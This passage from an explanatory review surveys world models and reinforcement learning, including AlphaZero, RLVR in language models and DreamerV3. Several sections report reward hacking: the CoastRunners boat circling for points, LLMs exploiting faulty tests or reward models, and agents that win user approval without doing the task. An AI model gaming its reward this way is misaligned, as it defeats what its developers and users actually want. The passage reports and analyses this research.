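A transformer can learn a real model of orbits, but that model may be Kepler's rather than Newton's. The Keplerian model predicted better than the Newtonian one because it was less sensitive to noise. The transformer learned Newton's model only when the researchers limited it to two positions, knowing that Newton's equations need no more. They also relied on probes, which show that the force is present in the activations but not that the network would apply it to a new problem.

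### Physical prediction in frontier models

These small networks now provide little evidence about frontier LLMs, which have trained on physics textbooks, code and images as well as street directions. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, with no indication that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor.

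Current models do well on the kinds of physics problems students are given. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert review of six leading benchmarks, which found that frontier models solve well-defined problems with near-perfect accuracy once errors in the questions and grading are corrected. On one benchmark, the corrections raised the top score from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Predicting what will happen in an unfamiliar scene is harder. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) gave 30 models pictures of chain reactions made of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and asked which of the people in the picture would be killed. The two scenes in each of the 427 pairs differed in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, which determined whether one particular person survived. A model that gives the same answer to both scenes scores 50% on that person. GPT-6 Astra scored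 75%, but was completely right about both scenes in only 39% of pairs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% on a smaller set. Four other Claude models, tested on the full set, scored 57–61% and often gave identical answers to both scenes.

Misreading the picture explains little of this, since replacing it with exact coordinates barely helped the three Claude models that took both versions. Pointing out the decisive step didn't help much either. Writing out the necessary calculation, with quantities such as speeds that a still picture can't show, raised the four Claude models' scores to 82–86%. Ferrara concludes that models can use the decisive quantity but don't work it out unprompted. This conclusion fits the Claude models better than GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose only from 75% to 80%.

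The test also has no human baseline, and people might find such finely balanced scenes difficult too. The models had no tools for running simulations, so the scores reflect only their unaided predictions. An agent that could write and run a physics program might do better.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found a similar weakness with invented laws of nature. In the hardest of three worlds, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. The experiment had only 45 trials, so it adds modest evidence of this weakness.

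### Spatial reasoning

Results on spatial reasoning have improved quickly, at least for one model. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with human scores from existing benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, scoring 96.0 against their 95.8, and came close on problems with three dimensions or several viewpoints, scoring 89.6 against their 94.1. None of the other five models scored above 77.2 on the three-dimensional problems. Precise measurement remains a weakness. When reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from several images, even the best model had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised system.

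Older models did much worse on other tests. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61 on a broad set of spatial tasks, while people scored 88. The gap was widest on problems about perspective. These scores can't be compared directly with Astra's because the tasks differ.

Tests of navigation inside buildings differ in how much they depend on an internal map. GPT-6 Astra reached its target in 78% of simulated navigation tasks, using only first-person images and no map. It could look again after moving and go around obstacles it had run into. *Mind over Space* (2026) instead tested mental navigation, which requires a model to remember the layout and plan a route through it. Models available in early 2026 succeeded about 5% of the time on average, and they put landmarks in largely the wrong places on the maps they produced. Astra's success at ordinary navigation doesn't show whether it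 would do better on this test, because frequent observations can make up for a poor internal map.

### What a probe, an intervention and a detour can establish

A probe shows only that a network's activations contain certain information. Probes could read the current intersection from the taxi networks' activations, yet two of the three networks lost their way after a few forced turns. An intervention can also show that a network uses the information, but only for the output being measured, which for Othello-GPT was the set of legal moves. A detour tests whether the network's knowledge fits together well enough for it to continue from a situation it didn't choose, but a failure doesn't reveal which part of that knowledge is wrong.

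Outside researchers can run detour tests on any model they can query, but they need access to a model's activations to use probes and interventions. Most of the evidence about the leading closed models is therefore behavioural. It also lacks the comparison that matters most for the alternatives, which is with dedicated world models. Ferrara tested only vision-language models, so their low scores don't show whether a dedicated world model such as JEPA would predict the same scenes better.

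## Reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch in games

An LLM learns about the world mostly from records that people made, while an RL agent trained from scratch starts without those records and produces its own data by acting and observing the results. Researchers have developed such agents mainly in games, where a computer can easily play millions of rounds and the score is a clear measure of how well the agent played.

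### How an agent learns what a situation is worth

The *state* is the situation the agent faces, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and an *action* is a move available there. Each action leads to a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's way of choosing actions is its *policy*. A good policy sometimes gives up reward now for more later, as when a chess player sacrifices a piece, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards. Most agents discount this sum, multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

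The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. It could wait until the end of each game before correcting its estimates, but temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, corrects them after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

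Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the state it has reached, and α sets how far one experience can move the estimate. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing anywhere else. It values its current square at 0.5 and steps to a square it values at 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate for the old square would be 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.22 higher than the current one. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 0.522. The agent has learned from a step that brought no reward, and over many walks the value of the exit spreads back through the maze. The weakness is that errors spread too, because the agent uses one estimate to correct another. The dopamine system in animal brains seems to use the same algorithm, according to Transformer.

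### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. It used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

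Before each move the program runs 800 simulations, which build up a tree of possible continuations. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after move *a*, and *P* is the probability the policy output gave it. *N(s)* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *N(s,a)* is the number that took move *a*, and *c* sets how much the search explores. In a position with 100 visits and *c* set to 1.5, a favourite move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits scores 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60. A less promising move with an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.3 and only nine visits scores 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.3, its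 bonus shrinks with each visit, and after six more visits the favourite has the higher score again.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each option. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and stores every position with its visit counts and the final result.

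Training then changes the network so that its policy output comes closer to the visit counts and its value output closer to the actual results of the games. Search finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so learning to imitate the search improves the network, which makes later searches better. AlphaZero trains the value output on final results, so it avoids correcting one estimate with another.

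*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with first showing that one program could be both general and strong.

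The four-hour figure is a little misleading, since 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel, and the full chess training run included 44 million games. Chess programmers objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish with an odd time limit and too little memory. A longer match of 1,000 games under better conditions answered most of these objections. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

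Volunteers later rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, which chess players routinely use for analysis. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their program and kept its fast search. This hybrid has done at least as well as the chess programs that learned from scratch.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

AlphaZero learned to play using a procedure that people had designed. In *Nature*, a Google DeepMind team that included Silver (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) described using a second neural network, which they call a meta-network, to design the learning procedure instead. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The agents also output extra numbers with no assigned meaning, so that the meta-network could learn how to use them.

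The meta-network started with random weights, so its first instructions were useless. A large population of agents, each in its own game, learned by following its instructions. The researchers measured how well the agents performed, then changed the meta-network in ways they calculated would have improved that performance. After many rounds they froze the resulting rule, DiscoRL, and used it to train new agents. Some of the numbers with no assigned meaning had come to predict upcoming events, such as large rewards or changes in the agent's certainty about its actions.

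Oh and colleagues trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it without further adjustment on two new collections: ProcGen, whose levels are generated by a program, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing rules or was competitive with them, and it improved as the training games became more numerous and varied. Agents still had to learn to play the new games from scratch, because only the learning rule carried over.

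Finding the Disco57 rule took about 34.2 billion steps of play, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up. An agent taking ten steps a second would need more than a century to collect that much experience.

DiscoRL doesn't always outperform other algorithms. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared it with another learned rule, OPEN, and with PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, in 240 runs on two games. DiscoRL beat OPEN in several Breakout settings, but OPEN and PPO each beat DiscoRL in several Freeway settings. The systems used different networks and update schedules, so the results can't be attributed to the rules themselves. The runs were also short, at 464,000 interactions each, whereas the agents used to develop DiscoRL each ran for at least 20 million steps.

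LLMs can also do this kind of design work. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote RL algorithms and kept the versions that worked. Across 17 simulated control tasks, the rewritten versions of one standard algorithm had a median improvement of 39.8%. Some gains were within the noise, such as 1.4% for a four-legged "ant", but a simulated cheetah's running score more than doubled. The agents still learned by trial and error, but the ideas for improving them came from a model trained on human text.

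### Three plans for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI is about to depend less on human data. In fields such as mathematics and coding, they say, developers have used up most of the high-quality text that could improve a model, and text can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. An agent can keep generating new experience, which becomes more informative as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, to act through tools and sensors as well as words, and to learn from rewards based on measured consequences. They write that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves room to start with a pretrained model, as some of their examples do.

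Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach a door. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every part keeps learning, including a separate learning rate for each weight. The agent builds its own abstractions in five steps. A household robot might form a feature for "the kettle is boiling", set itself the problem of making that true, and learn an option that does it. It would then learn a model of what the option leads to, including how long it takes, and use that model to plan how to make tea. Sutton told an audience at MIT that agents must discover such abstractions as they run because the world is too complex for engineers to supply them, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2026).

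Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build this. Their premise, which they call the big world hypothesis in Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to its current surroundings. Sutton estimates that fluent language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He calls LLMs a success for the bitter lesson because they made good use of enormous computing power, but also a warning because they depend on a finite supply of human text.

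Javed does not object to pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. But he doubts that today's models can be converted to keep learning, because a network would have to start learning how to learn at the beginning of its training. Oak Lab therefore wants to replace the way LLMs learn, but might keep much of their training data.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more radical plan. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing as investors, describe a "superlearner" that would learn everything from its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. NVIDIA, which is helping to build the computing system, explains that the engineering differs from an LLM's because pretraining runs a fixed dataset through the network, whereas an RL system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop, producing its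 data as it goes. The learner may also need new architectures and training algorithms.

These plans have produced few results so far. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is an essay and reports no new experiments. Sutton has presented OaK in talks since August 2025 and published parts of it, such as continual backpropagation, but by December 2026 nobody had demonstrated the complete agent. Ineffable had also released no results. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations after the company's computing cluster started in June, and forecast a first public result around February 2028. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Junhyuk Oh of the DiscoRL project will run RL there. On the maturity scale, learning from scratch is well established for board games, but a general learner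 without human data is still only a proposal.

### Where games differ from most work

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a short program can simulate chess exactly. If each attempt at a real-world task took a day, 44 million attempts would take about 120,000 years. Running many robots or software agents at once would reduce that time, but some settings, such as hospitals, cannot be copied a million times for training.

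The rules of chess also determine who won, whereas much professional work has no such test or has one that comes too late to be useful. A company might learn after three years that its strategy failed, without learning which of a thousand decisions caused the failure. Temporal-difference learning can use a late reward to update the estimated value of earlier steps, but only after enough attempts to estimate the values of the steps in between.

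Self-play also gives a beginner an opponent of its own standard, so even random play produces wins to learn from. An agent that types random characters into a code editor will almost never produce a working program, and it gets no reward for coming closer. Human examples help most at this early stage. DeepMind used them even for a video game, StarCraft II, where its 2019 system AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human matches. Three of Ineffable's new cofounders worked on AlphaStar with Silver, according to Kahn.

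Human conventions are even harder to learn from scratch. An agent can discover a strong chess opening through self-play because the rules determine which openings are strong. But logic and physics don't determine that "bank" can mean the side of a river, or what a court will accept as a contract, so an agent can learn such things only from people or from what they have written.

Silver and Sutton argue that the world's many measurements can make up for the shortage of clear rewards. An agent that helps someone get fit could use heart rate, sleep and step count, and one that teaches Spanish could use exam results. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward, and feedback from the user would adjust the combination. This would considerably widen the range of trainable tasks, though some signals would still be infrequent, since an exam gives only one result for months of teaching.

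The proponents disagree about simulators. NVIDIA describes Ineffable's systems as learning through simulation as well as experience. Sutton thinks any simulator that people write is tiny compared with the world, and wrong in ways that matter. When Sequoia's interviewers objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and keep correcting them. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience and fix them when a prediction fails.

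Sutton concedes that agents cannot yet learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and says that AlphaGo and mathematical proof systems could plan because people already knew the rules. He overstates the gap, since agents such as MuZero and Dreamer learn a model and use it to plan or practise. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent yet plans with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

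On conventions, Javed says an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. This is sensible, but it reintroduces human data, which is hard to reconcile with Ineffable's aim of learning without it.

### When the reward is not what people want

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game OpenAI used in an experiment, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely to keep hitting them, catching fire and ramming other boats. OpenAI reported that the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

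The agent had correctly learned the task that the score defined. Suppose that circling earns one point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling forever is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so an agent that maximises reward will finish the race only if finishing is worth more than that. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification, meaning that the reward a designer specified differs from what the designer wanted. A more capable learner makes the problem worse because it is better at finding ways to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. AlphaZero's success does not show that other agents will avoid this problem, because winning at chess was exactly what its designers wanted.

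A person asked to win a boat race already knows they shouldn't set the boat on fire. LLMs get much of this background knowledge from human writing, which is why Marblestone told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising them before agents that learn from scratch.

Experiments support the idea that pretraining shapes a model's values, but also suggest that it can make them worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what the training text says about AI affects how the resulting model behaves, so discussion of misaligned AI can help to produce it. LLMs have an advantage over agents trained from scratch because they start RL with values learned in pretraining, but they can still exploit a misspecified reward, such as a faulty test.

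Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting for long periods with little supervision bring new risks. They suggest making the reward adjustable so that people could correct it when they saw it going wrong. They add that physical experiments take time, which would slow an agent's progress. Correction works if the harm is visible and reversible, as it was in the lagoon. An agent running a power grid might do serious damage before anyone adjusted its reward, and one that learned from users' approval could find ways to win approval without doing the job.

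An agent without human data would also have to learn what approval and distress look like before it could respond to them. Oak Lab's approach could avoid that difficulty by starting from human text, but its agents would keep changing their weights after release, and developers would need a way to check that the agents had kept their original values.

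## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to language models

Unlike an agent that starts from scratch, a pretrained LLM writes working code often enough for RL to have successes to reinforce. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, depends on these early successes. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives LLMs new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

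### One training step

The model writes several answers to the same problem, such as a competition question with a numerical answer or a coding task with tests. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

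A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others in its group. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

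GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces bad steps in an answer that ends well. It limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. It needs less compute than PPO, which usually trains a second network of similar size to estimate values.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that RL can greatly improve an LLM's reasoning without worked examples. The researchers started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a simple format, with the reasoning before the answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

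The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

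R1-Zero still depended heavily on human text. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's own reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance.

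### Whether RL creates new ability

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has that 2% chance on every problem in a set, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt score rises from 2% to 50%, but its score over 100 attempts falls from 87% to 50%.

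Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They tested mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, mainly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

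Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps a model find good answers more efficiently but doesn't extend what the base model can do. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to answers from its RL-trained version, but they checked this on only two problems.

A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that RL then helps at every *k*. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The reversal also appeared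 in coding, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with puzzles that the base model could not solve. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by coloured patterns, and invented a new notation so that no solutions could be in the training data. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed all 100 test puzzles in one family despite 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR also failed, because it had nothing to reinforce when a group of attempts contained no correct answers.

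Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

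RL can also help when a model uses tools, because the model can use the result of one search to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small collection of texts. On 100 new questions that needed two dependent searches, the number it solved within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. A copy trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the new ones. The RL version solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

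### The dispute in 2026

Recent experiments suggest that whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a language model can solve depends on how well the base model already does. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, single-attempt scores usually rose while pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, fell. On BoxNet, a task that the base models rarely solved, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

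Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. After RL, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search, a much faster method. Sixteen answers can easily miss a rare strategy, though. A strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers would be absent from all 16 about 72% of the time.

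RL can also add and remove abilities in the same run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some during RL, but as training continued, it increasingly failed at others it had previously been able to solve.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, traced this trade-off to the difficulty of the training problems. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on easy problems, hard problems or a full mathematics dataset, and measured the percentage of test problems each copy solved within 128 attempts:

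| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full dataset | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard problems only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy problems only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard problems did the least damage, though the two gains are small. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model's overall score fell because it forgot easier problems, but its score on problems the base model had never solved kept rising. This helps reconcile the earlier results, since scores on a benchmark full of familiar problems mostly reflect the forgetting, while scores on an unfamiliar one like BoxNet mostly reflect the gains.

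Nguyen and colleagues also found that RL leaves a model close to its base model. A straight-line extrapolation from the base model predicted the outputs of RL-trained models almost exactly, but failed badly for models fine-tuned on worked examples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

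Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, an LLM gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve everything. A strategy that works once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024. If RL raises its frequency to one in 100, it will almost certainly appear, even though the model could already produce it. If an ability is new only when its original probability was zero, AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since its untrained network could have played a brilliant game by chance. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the original model failed 12,800 times in a row, so its success rate was probably below one in 4,000. RL raised that rate to nearly 100%, which in any practical sense created an ability.

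Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may not represent how RL affects frontier models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. During large-scale RL, its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice, whereas the run in which Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall used only 2,000 problems, which may explain part of the difference in results.

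### Returns from more computing power

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the computing power that went into pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. OpenAI then increased its RL computing more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. To find out what such increases buy, Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

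$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the initial success rate, *R_C* is the rate after an amount of computing *C*, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the amount of computing that produces half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, reaching 80% of the possible gain takes four times *C*_mid and reaching 90% takes nine times, so the last few points require a lot of computing.

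Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Some technical choices changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

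These ceilings apply to one model and one set of training problems, and the scores were measured on new problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts from such curves were more accurate for some subjects and training mixtures than for others.

More pretraining also improves the results of RL. Cursor gave copies of a model with 30 billion parameters different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by a little fine-tuning and identical RL. The copies that were better at predicting code before RL earned more reward after it. This is a practical reason to combine the two methods, but it doesn't test Silver's proposal to drop pretraining.

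### Tasks without an automatic check

Tests can check code, and proof checkers can check formal mathematics, but no simple program can tell whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is sensible. Many of the office tasks for which Epoch found models inadequate are also beyond what a simple program can judge. Developers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that this approach is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the LLM learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

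For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for mathematics and code. For general helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had ranked. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. That stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. GPT-4 judged the ArenaHard answers, so the larger gain may not mean that the answers became more useful to people.

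Even in coding, tests measure only part of what users want. Cursor added rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model also began to write long reasoning in code comments, and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's staff had to watch for such habits and occasionally add new rewards to correct them.

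## Agents that learn a simulator and practise inside it

Reinforcement learning involves many failed attempts, which are practical for a language model but not for a robot, so a robot has more to gain from practising in a simulator.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, which could include an LLM. In RL the term usually refers more narrowly to an encoder that compresses what the agent observes into a latent state, and a network that predicts the next state and reward from that state and an action. The agent can chain these predictions into imagined futures, then search through them before each move, as MuZero does, or train a policy on them, as Dreamer does.

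### MuZero

AlphaZero's search relied on a program that applied the rules of chess to compute the position after any move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses learned networks instead. One network encodes the board or screen as a latent state. Another takes a latent state and a move, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third estimates the value of a latent state and the probability of each move, as AlphaZero's network does for real positions. The search then works much as before, but everything in the tree beyond the current position is predicted.

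MuZero trains by replaying short stretches of its own games and adjusting all three networks to better predict the rewards, results and search choices in those games. The latent state doesn't have to resemble the board, so it can leave out anything irrelevant to these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play Atari games. However, the model has little to learn from when rewards are rare, and a state built around one game's score may omit information needed for another goal.

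### DreamerV3

Dreamer's world model also learns from the images themselves. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, whose core is

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t),\qquad \hat r_t\sim p(\hat r_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

Here *z* is a compressed description of the current image, *h* is a running memory of what has happened so far, *a* is the action and *r* is the reward. Hats mark predictions. An encoder computes *z* from the real image while the agent is playing, but while it is imagining, the model predicts *z* without using any images. During training, a decoder also has to reconstruct each image from *h* and *z*, so the latent state must retain what was visible.

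The imagined sequences train two more networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Each sequence starts from a situation in the agent's real experience and runs for 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without searching ahead, and the new experience goes back into training the world model.

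RL algorithms usually need careful tuning for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. It managed this partly by compressing large numbers with a logarithm, so that a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a reward of 10 becomes 2.4. It scored higher than MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power, and on the DMLab tasks it beat agents that had ten times as much experience.

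DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where finding a diamond means collecting and crafting a series of 12 items in a randomly generated world. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, without any human examples. Each agent trained on one GPU for nine days, whereas OpenAI's earlier VPT agent needed human recordings and 720 GPUs for nine days. The comparison is somewhat skewed in DreamerV3's favour, because it had simplified commands for crafting while VPT used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The result also counts every agent that found a diamond at least once, which is easier than finding one reliably.

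Hafner and colleagues also found that performance fell much further when they stopped image reconstruction from shaping the latent state than when they stopped rewards and values from doing so. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that predicting every detail of an image is wasteful. It may not hold outside video games, where a few pixels can decide the outcome, because real scenes contain far more irrelevant detail.

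### Dreamer 4

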